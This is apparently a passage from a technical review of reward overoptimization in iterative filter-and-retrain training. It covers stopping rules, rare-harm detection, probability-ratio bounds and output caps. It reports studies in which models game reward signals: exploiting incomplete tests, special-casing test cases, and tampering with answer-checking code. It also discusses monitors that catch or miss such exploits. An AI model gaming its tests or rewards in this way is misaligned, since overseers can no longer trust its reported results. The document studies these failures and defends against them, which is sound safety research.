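A second reward model is easy to use as a held-out measure, but it may be wrong in the same places as the first. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that training against one reward model does not always raise the score from another trained on the same data, so the second can expose some of the first one's errors. It also found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when only their fine-tuning differed, but some exploits still got high scores from every member. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when an ensemble's members share a bias, training leads to the model that is best for the biased average reward. Human judgements or a program that checks the result are safer measures for deciding when to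 stop, provided the proxy reward was not built to imitate them.

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) recommend stopping after the evaluation score declines twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. They tested this on simulated RLHF runs, of which 60% overoptimized and 40% kept improving. The rule stopped 99.3% of the overoptimizing runs and 1.5% of the improving ones. Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught 38.3% of the overoptimizing runs, because the loss levels off in improving runs too. The two-decline rule was less accurate when evaluations were noisier. At the highest noise level tested, it stopped 69.6% of overoptimizing runs and 14% of improving ones.

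These figures depend on the curves that Zhang and colleagues assumed, in which quality rises to a peak and then clearly falls. But some runs have no peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, describes a run in which the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. A rule that waits for a decline might never stop such a run, or might stop it because of noise. The designer should also require each new checkpoint to beat the base model by more than the evaluation's error, and release the base model if none does.

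A designer also can't skip the evaluations and copy a stopping point from an earlier project, such as the plateau Wolf and colleagues saw after three iterations. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, and noted when a model first exploited a loophole in at least half of its attempts. The timing varied between repeats of the same recipe, and a higher initial rate of exploitation did not always make it earlier. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made it earlier, as did drawing more samples per problem. Their simulator, fitted to a few smaller runs, predicted the median time for a new recipe with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five actual runs of that recipe. These predictions can help a designer choose a recipe, but a mild loop should stop long before the model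 exploits the reward in half its attempts.

### What the released model is guaranteed

Under exact training, the released checkpoint has the ratio bound of the round that produced it, and stopping early adds no further bound. For example, if each round keeps the top 10% of outputs, the second-round model is at most 100 times as likely as the base model to give any particular output, even if the loop ran for six rounds before the designer applied the stopping rule and went back to that model.

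With finite samples, the bound holds only on average over all possible runs, and choosing a checkpoint after seeing the results can undo that average. Suppose replay holds the average ratio to M in every round, and the designer picks one of T checkpoints. The probability that the chosen model gives output x can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for all T, so on average over runs

E[π_chosen(x)] ≤ E[π₁(x)] + … + E[π_T(x)] ≤ T · M · p₀(x)

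With M = 10 and five checkpoints, the guaranteed ratio is 50. The worst case arises only if the held-out measure favours the harmful output, because selection then picks whichever checkpoint happened to learn it. If the measure penalizes the output, selection lowers the risk. A designer who doesn't know which case applies should divide the budget by the number of checkpoints. In a plain top-10% loop, the bounds for three rounds are 10, 100 and 1,000. Their sum is 1,110, only 11% above the last round's bound.

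### How late a rare harm becomes visible

If a model produces a harm at rate p, the chance that n independent outputs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So if 10,000 outputs contain no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03% at 95% confidence, which is 300 times the rate of a one-in-a-million harm.

The table shows the chance that an evaluation contains at least one example of the harm discussed earlier, which starts at one in a million and grows tenfold in every round.

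| Model | Rate of harm | 1,000 outputs | 10,000 outputs | 1 million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.001% | 1% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| After round 2 | 0.01% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| After round 3 | 0.1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| After round 4 | 1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Evaluating ten times as many outputs reveals the harm one round earlier. With 10,000 outputs, the harm will very likely appear among them by round three. That leaves two rounds before it makes up a tenth of the model's output and three before it makes up all of it.

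Suppose the designer stops training when the evaluations first detect harm and releases the previous round's checkpoint. In about a third of runs, the evaluations miss the harm in rounds one and two and detect it in round three, so the designer releases the round-two model. That model produces intolerable outputs at 100 times the base model's rate, which is ten times the limit of one in 100,000 set by the company in the earlier example. Over the company's 10,000 outputs, the chance of at least one intolerable output would be 63%, compared with the 10% it had accepted.

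All this assumes that the evaluators recognise the harm and treat one example as a reason to stop. A rule based on average quality stops training much later. Suppose the held-out score runs from 0 to 1, ordinary outputs average 0.7, harmful ones get 0, and each round of filtering raises the ordinary average by 0.01. The harm lowers the overall average by less than 0.001 after round three and by about 0.007 after round four, so the average keeps rising through round four and then drops sharply in round five. The round-four checkpoint therefore scores best, although it gives the harmful output once in every hundred samples, 10,000 times the base rate.

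*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to draw out an unwanted behaviour, then uses the upper tail of these probabilities to forecast the risk over a much larger number of queries. The forecast can fail if the test queries don't resemble later ones or don't represent the tail well. It also covers only behaviours that someone has specified, and in a filter-and-retrain loop the designer would have to repeat it for every new model.

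### Looking at the same held-out data again

The 3/n rule assumes that the model doesn't depend on the data used to evaluate it. This may no longer hold after the first round, because the earlier results influenced what happened next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists "checking a stopping condition", tuning a model's settings and choosing its features among the common ways of reusing held-out data.

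How much harm this does depends on how much information flows back into the loop. Dwork and colleagues show that if earlier results can take N different forms, the chance that a later conclusion fails is at most N times what it would be on fresh data. Suppose the loop receives only a decision to continue or stop. Each round can then be reached in only one way, with "continue" as every earlier answer, so the designer needs to correct only for the number of evaluations. For 95% confidence across ten rounds, each evaluation needs 99.5% confidence. A clean set of 10,000 then rules out only rates above 0.053% in any one round, instead of rates above 0.03%.

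The allowance grows quickly if the designer uses the scores to adjust the reward, the filter or the training data. Ten scores with 100 possible values each allow 10²⁰ histories. For a model trained after all ten, the same argument guarantees only that the rate is below about 0.49%. This is a worst case, but it shows why the designer should fix the rule in advance and why the people who adjust the loop should see as little of the held-out data as possible.

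Dwork and colleagues also give a method, Thresholdout, for reusing held-out data safely. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and Thresholdout compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If not, the analyst gets a value with calibrated random noise added. The number of quantities Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits is at most quadratic in that size.

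Thresholdout detects overfitting to particular examples but not a faulty proxy, which can be just as wrong on held-out prompts as on training prompts, so it has to check the independent measure. Its guarantees are also too coarse for rare harms. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives confidence bounds for Thresholdout in which the margin at 95% confidence is at least about 4.5 times the threshold for disagreement, so a threshold of one percentage point gives a margin of at least about 4.5 points. If new prompts and judgements are practical to collect, drawing a fresh held-out set every round avoids the problem.

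### A stopping rule with a proof

A held-out measure shows a decline only after it has happened. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a rule for stopping training before true reward can fall, without measuring true reward during training. They studied Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions.

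They explain overoptimization geometrically. They describe an agent by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions, and the points agents can reach form a solid with flat faces. Total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Training moves the agent's point as far as possible in the proxy's direction.

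If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, training raises both at first, while its path runs through the inside of the solid. When the path hits a face, it has to continue along that face in the available direction closest to the proxy's, which may reduce the true reward. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's direction and increases the risk that the true reward declines.

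The stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward is at most φ + θ. The step is safe if this sum is below 90 degrees, which is the same as

(proxy gain of the step) / (length of the step) > sin θ · (length of the proxy's reward vector)

Training stops before the first step that fails this test. With θ = 30 degrees, for example, it stops before a step that would gain less than half as much proxy reward per unit of distance as a step directly in the proxy's direction.

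Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated processes. Across 30,400 data points, ordinary optimization of the proxy lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases. With the stopping rule, it never fell. But the rule also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. This happens because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most would still rise. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If θ is set too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

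For a language model, the state is the prompt and all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token replies, so nobody can write down the list of frequencies. Estimating it from samples takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. Even in the small worlds, Karwowski and colleagues had to approximate the path because an exact calculation was infeasible. The method also requires a value for θ, which they suggest estimating from expert judgements or from the way the reward was learned.

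For single replies to one prompt, the test can be rewritten in quantities introduced earlier. Weight every output by its base probability. The cosine of the angle between the two rewards then becomes their correlation ρ, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. If wₜ(x) is an output's ratio to the base model after round t, a round passes when

(proxy gain) / √(Σ p₀(x) · (wₜ₊₁(x) − wₜ(x))²) > √(1 − ρ²)

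with the gain measured in standard deviations under the base model. The table gives the correlation that each round needs if proxy scores follow a normal distribution.

| Kept share | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.995 | 0.9997 |

The first entry for the 10% filter is the threshold from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. By the second round, only a nearly perfect proxy guarantees an improvement in true quality in the worst case, because that round moves the model three times as far as the first for about half the gain. An ordinary proxy may well improve true quality in round two, but without that guarantee.

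Rare harms also make ρ hard to estimate. Suppose a proxy matches true quality perfectly except that it misses a harm that occurs in one in a million outputs and lowers true quality by 1,000 standard deviations. The true correlation is only 0.71, too low for even one round of top-10% filtering. But a sample of 10,000 base outputs has a 99% chance of containing no such harm, in which case the measured correlation would be 1.

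*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) derives an optimal stopping time for fine-tuning language models. It supports training for only a few passes over the data, partly because errors build up as training continues. But developers can't compute the stopping time directly. The theory is also about how well a model fits its target, and in a filter-and-retrain loop the target itself may be wrong.

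### Warning signs during training

Recent studies of language models mostly look for signs that exploitation has begun or is about to. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward. The model's pass rate on those tests rose to 86%, but its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. A designer with the complete tests could have gone back to the model from near step 100.

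Beigi and colleagues also found an earlier signal of exploitation. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how someone could exploit the tests. Two other language models graded the answers. The grades rose before exploitation became frequent, and checkpoints with high grades but few exploits tended to exploit the tests often after further training. In another experiment, they switched the reward to the complete tests partway through training. Visible exploitation fell, but the model could still describe the exploits, and it quickly returned to them when the flawed reward came back. A checkpoint with few exploits may therefore be a poor starting point for further rounds with the same reward.

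Once exploitation starts, there is little time to stop the run. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, it began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and in all but one of the affected runs the flawed behaviour became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. Their detector, which uses the training logs but not the unbiased score, dated the start to within 16 steps in five of six runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six. The successful detector compares early checkpoints with late ones, so it is better suited to choosing which checkpoint to release than to halting a run as soon as exploitation starts.

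Other signals come from the reward model or from training itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that KL divergence is a weak one, since a model can pick up a rewarded habit such as flattery with little effect on its overall KL. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that, in their reward model's internal representations, exploits stand out from the outputs of the model before reinforcement learning. They measure the share of outputs so unusual that fewer than 1% of the earlier model's outputs would be expected to be that unusual, and they propose stopping when this share climbs. But a 1% cutoff also flags about 1% of ordinary outputs, which can easily hide a harm that occurs once in 1,000.

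Ackermann and colleagues found that the size of the gradient can also give a warning. In their math experiment, the gradient grew as the trained model began to fool the language model judging it. This signal needs no held-out labels, but they caution that it could mislead if an exploit lies in a flat region of the reward.

In a filter-and-retrain loop, the fine-tuning gradient measures how well the model fits the kept outputs, so the designer would have to calculate the gradient of expected reward separately. Even then, that gradient would reveal an exploit only after it had become fairly common, because an exploit that appears once in a million samples adds almost nothing to the gradient.

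Once a monitor's score affects training, it is part of the proxy reward, and the designer needs a different measure to decide when to stop. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that adding monitors to the reward kept reward hacking low in three runs with each of two monitors. Afterwards, the monitors still flagged nearly all the exploits in a fixed set of 553 labelled responses. But because those responses were supplied text, the test didn't measure whether the monitors would catch new exploits written by the trained models.

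## Checking and enforcing the limit on the trained model

The ratio bounds for round caps, anchors and replay hold for the model that exact training would produce. The released network only approximates that model, so it can exceed M even if the designer followed every rule. But the designer can compute the probability a language model assigns to any text, and can therefore measure the ratio on the finished network. A simple rule applied to each output can also enforce the limit, whatever happened in training.

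### How a trained network can exceed its bound

Unlucky samples and imperfect fitting can push a network past its bound, and so can sampling settings chosen after training. Developers often sample at a low temperature, which raises each token's probability to a power and rescales the results. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 one-token answers, all equally likely under the base model, and one of them is harmful. Training makes the harmful answer ten times likelier, at 1%, and leaves the others equal. At temperature 0.5 its probability rises to about 9%, more than 90 times the base rate, although the network met a limit of 10 times at temperature 1.

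Generalization is harder to calculate. If a filter removes every bad output, exact training gives a model that never produces one on the training prompts. The forum post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment in which the rate of bad outputs went up instead. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. They counted a solution as a hack if it contained special code to pass a particular test. When the prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, 28% of its solutions were hacks.

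They then drew ten solutions per problem and kept only the honest ones. A language model judged the solutions, and the experimenters also checked many by hand, removing two or three hacks it had missed. This left 146 examples. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the hack-encouraging prompt, it hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell when they kept the prompt during training.

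The reasoning before the code probably explains the difference. Half of the kept examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. Training without the prompt may have taught the model to think about the tests without being asked. The experimenters had not yet trained on the code alone, which would help test this explanation. Training on the same examples raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

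A loop that samples and trains with the same prompt is closer to the run in which hacking fell. If the prompts differ, the factor of 1/q doesn't apply, because the filtered samples came from a different distribution. The researchers don't think this mechanism explains reward hacking in today's frontier models, and they confirmed it only on this set of problems and a multiple-choice version. Still, a filter that checks only final answers can leave reasoning in the data that makes later answers worse.

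Most filters also let some bad outputs through. *Countdown-Code* introduces a test environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the code that checks its answer. Models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning data was contaminated.

### Measuring the ratio

The designer can check the finished network in four steps:

1. For each prompt, sample many outputs from the trained model with the settings that users will get.
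2. Add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each output under the trained model, and do the same under the base model. Each model's probabilities must reflect its sampling settings, which for the base model are those used to measure its rate of harm.
3. Subtract the base total from the trained total. The result is the output's log ratio, ln(p(x)/p₀(x)), where p is the trained model.
4. For each prompt, report the mean, the upper quantiles and the largest value, and compare them with ln M.

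The mean log ratio of the sampled outputs estimates the KL divergence. After one exact top-10% filter, every sampled output would have a log ratio of 2.3. After one exact best-of-4 selection, none would exceed 1.4. Log ratios above these values mean that training has overshot.

All three statistics are necessary. Suppose training has raised the probability of a harmful output on some prompt from one in a million to 1% and changed little else. The mean log ratio is then only 0.08 nats, and the 95th percentile is slightly below zero. The harmful output itself has a log ratio of 9.2, but 100 samples will miss it 37% of the time, so the largest observed value is only a lower bound on the true maximum. If training had instead raised the output's probability a millionfold, from one in a trillion to one in a million, even 10,000 samples would miss it 99% of the time.

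*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a fine-tuned model can meet a limit on its average loss of safety across prompts while becoming less safe on a substantial fraction of them. It therefore requires the loss of safety to stay below a threshold on most of the safety examples.

A clean sample does support a weaker guarantee. Let δ be the share of the trained model's outputs whose ratio exceeds M. For any set of outputs E,

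p(E) ≤ M · p₀(E) + δ

because the outputs within the limit contribute at most M · p₀(E), and the rest at most δ. If none of 300,000 samples for a prompt exceeds the limit, δ is below 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. With M = 10, a harm that the base model produces once in a million outputs then has a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. Directly counting harmful outputs takes a similar number of samples, but someone has to recognise the harm. The ratio check works automatically and covers harms nobody has thought of. If the samples come from many prompts, however, δ is only an average over them.

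Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) prove a similar inequality for KL in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. If nearly all of a model's outputs have log ratios close to the mean, a KL limit works almost like a ratio limit, apart from a small added probability for the exceptions. A designer can therefore use the spread of the log ratios to judge how far to trust the KL value.

The designer can also score texts that the model hasn't produced, such as harmful answers that testers have collected. The designer compares each answer's probability before and after training to see whether training has made it more likely, even if it would appear only once in 10³⁰ samples. This check covers only the exact wordings in the collection.

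### Reading KL values from real training runs

A quantilizer that keeps a share q has a KL divergence of ln(1/q). To convert a measured KL value into an equivalent kept share, the designer computes e^(−KL):

| KL divergence | Equivalent kept share | Equivalent number of top-10% rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 nats | 10% | 1 |
| 10 nats | 1 in 22,000 | 4.3 |
| 20 nats | 1 in 490 million | 8.7 |
| 50 nats | 2 × 10⁻²² | 22 |
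| 200 nats | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 87 |

The lower rows are within the range of ordinary experiments. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty strength of only 0.0001, and their method of pooling all the preference labels had its clearest advantage at a KL of between 50 and 200 nats. Iterations that started from the previous model began at a high KL because the divergence from earlier iterations carried over.

KL divergence is an average of log probability ratios, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A KL of 50 nats on a prompt therefore means that at least one output has become at least 5 × 10²¹ times likelier. A high KL can rule out a modest M, but M may still be large when the KL is low.

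A model at 50 nats isn't necessarily dangerous. Log ratios add up over tokens, so 50 nats over a 200-token answer is 0.25 nats per token, which is like making each token about 28% more likely. A new tone or layout could account for much of that. But a change in substance could produce the same number, so the original guarantee is no longer informative about the model.

Measuring the divergence is also more accurate than relying on the best-of-n bound, which is 5.9 nats at n = 1,024. Beirami and colleagues show that when a prompt has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

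### Capping the ratio of every output

Sampling can't find the true maximum ratio, but the designer can enforce a limit without knowing it. For each request:

1. Draw an output x from the trained model.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, M · p₀(x)/p(x)).
3. If the rule rejects it, discard it and return a fresh output from the base model.

An output within the limit always passes. One that has become 100 times too likely passes once in 100 draws. Let A be the overall acceptance rate. The probability that the user receives x is

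min(p(x), M · p₀(x)) + (1 − A) · p₀(x) ≤ (M + 1) · p₀(x)

The first term is the chance of drawing and accepting x, and the second is the chance of getting it from the base model after a rejection. The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so the limit holds even with unlucky samples, poor fitting, reference resets or an attacker who controls the reward. For a total limit of 10, the designer sets M = 9 in the rule.

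Suppose training has gone badly and the model now gives a one-in-a-million harmful output 10% of the time. The other 90% are good outputs, each nine times as likely as under the base model. With M = 9, the cap gives:

| Kind of output | Base model | Trained model | Chance of acceptance | What users receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.0001% | 10% | 0.009% | 0.0009% |
| Good | 10% | 90% | 100% | 91% |
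| Ordinary | 90% | 0% | – | 9% |

The rate of harm falls from one in 10 to about one in 110,000. Quality doesn't drop, because the rule rejects almost nothing except the harmful output, and a tenth of the replacements from the base model are good.

The cap works less well after heavy selection. One exact top-10% round makes every kept output ten times as likely, so a cap at M = 9 accepts 90% of them. Users then receive outputs that average the 90.5th base percentile, compared with the 95th without the cap. After three rounds the ratio is 1,000 and the cap accepts only 0.9%, so users get the base model's output more than 99% of the time and the average falls to the 50.5th percentile. A designer who relies on the cap still has to stop training near the limit, because extra rounds make the outputs users receive worse.

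### Published methods that use the ratio

Vyas and colleagues developed almost the same rule to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. They compare a model trained on everything with "safe" models, each trained without some of the works. One version of their method samples an output x from the full model and accepts it with probability min(1, 2ᵏ · q(x)/p(x)), resampling until one is accepted. Here p(x) is the probability the full model gives x, q(x) is the lowest probability any safe model gives it, and k is a limit in bits.

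Drawing again after a rejection weakens the bound because it divides each accepted output's probability by the acceptance rate, A. The limit becomes M/A, and each answer takes 1/A attempts on average. In the three-round example, with M = 9 and A = 0.9%, the limit would be 1,000. Returning a base-model output instead keeps the limit at M + 1 and needs only one extra draw. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses a sampler with a similar fallback, which returns a draw from the base distribution if every attempt fails.

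Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two images to an image model's training data, so that the copies made up about 2% of it, and the model often reproduced them. A version of the method with a hard cutoff at 500 bits rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images that passed was a copy. A limit of 2⁵⁰⁰ is useless as a guarantee against one-in-a-million harms, but the cutoff worked here because the log ratios fell into two separate groups, with all the copies in the higher one.

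*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio for safety more generally and sets the limit from data. The user states how much risk is acceptable. The method reweights outputs from a safe model to estimate the risk at each ratio limit, and raises the limit step by step until a cautious estimate exceeds the acceptable level. In a simulated task modelled on designing biological molecules, over 80% of the uncontrolled model's proposals eventually broke the rules. Moderate limits reduced that share and slightly improved the search, probably because it wasted fewer trials on impossible designs.

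The guarantee in Prinster and colleagues' method holds on average over prompts and over the data used to set the limit, up to a term for how sensitive the chosen limit is to single observations. The method needs a score for each harm. Its cautious risk estimate allows for one unseen harmful output at the largest possible weight, so guaranteeing a risk of one in 100,000 at a ratio limit of 10 takes at least about a million scored outputs.

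*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a ratio test to keep a chatbot on its subject. The comparison model is small and trained only on text from that subject. It doesn't receive the user's prompt, so a malicious prompt can't directly change the probability the model assigns to an answer. If every attempt fails the test, the system declines to answer.

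On medical questions, one method could guarantee that no off-topic answer in the test set had a probability above 10⁻⁵, whatever the prompt. This lowered the score on a medical benchmark from 73.4% to 66.7%. Tightening the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ lowered the score to 47.7%. The guarantee applies to each answer separately, so it doesn't limit the total probability of all off-topic answers.

### Where the cap fails

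Running the cap requires both models. The base model scores every output, which is faster than writing one, and writes a replacement after each rejection. The system also can't show an answer until it is complete, because the test uses the whole text. Anyone who has the trained weights can run them without the cap.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by limiting the divergence token by token. It blends the two models' next-token probabilities and carries any unused allowance forward, so that the KL divergence of the whole output stays within a fixed total. With a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model and a 70-billion-parameter main model, generation took about 1.1 times as long. The slowdown would be larger in a filter-and-retrain loop, where the two models are usually the same size. A KL limit does little to limit rare harms, but He and colleagues extend the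 guarantee to the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities.

Length is the most serious problem because, as Emde and colleagues point out, small ratios compound over the tokens of an answer. Suppose harmless changes of style make each token of a typical answer 10% likelier. The ratio passes 10 after 25 tokens and reaches 190 million after 200. A cap at M = 9 would reject almost every long answer, and users would get the base model.

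Models differ by this much even without any selection. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models on separate parts of the same text collection and combined them by taking the lower of their two probabilities for each token. On average, the combined model's probability for a token could be up to 17% (0.23 bits) higher than either original's. If it were that much higher at every token of a 200-token answer, the combined model's probability for the whole answer would be about 50 trillion times the original's.

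Emde and colleagues let the limit grow with length, which keeps long answers usable. But a limit of 10% per token lets a 200-token answer become up to 190 million times as likely as under the base model, so it gives no useful bound if the base model produces the harm once in a million outputs. The limit still helps in their setting because the comparison model gives long off-topic answers extremely low probabilities.

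Ideally, the designer would limit changes in what answers do and ignore changes in wording. The probability of giving a piece of advice, for example, may have barely changed even if every sentence has. But calculating that probability means adding up the probabilities of all the ways to phrase the advice. Vyas and colleagues faced the same difficulty with images, where many sequences of generation steps can lead to one picture. They had to apply their limit to the whole sequence, which they say is partly why their threshold was so high. A strict limit is therefore most practical for short outputs, such as a choice from a menu or a command to another program.

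The cap also applies to each request separately. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) criticizes the copyright guarantee for protecting against a single prompt but not against many. Capping whole sessions would cover harms that need several outputs, but the extra length makes rejection more likely.

The cap can't repair a bad base model, because it limits harm only relative to that model. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require one trusted model. It picks one of several models at random, draws an output from it, and is more likely to accept that output if the other models also give it a high probability. If it accepts no output after R attempts, the system gives no answer.

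The chance of harm is at most R times the average for the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which models those are. Suppose two of three models produce a harm once in a million outputs and the third always produces it. If the designer sets the method to rely on two safe models and allows ten attempts (R = 10), the chance is at most one in 100,000. The bound also covers harms that no inspection of the output could find, such as a hidden message in an image.

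The method works only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the system would rarely answer. Models trained from the same base would overlap more, but they could share its faults.
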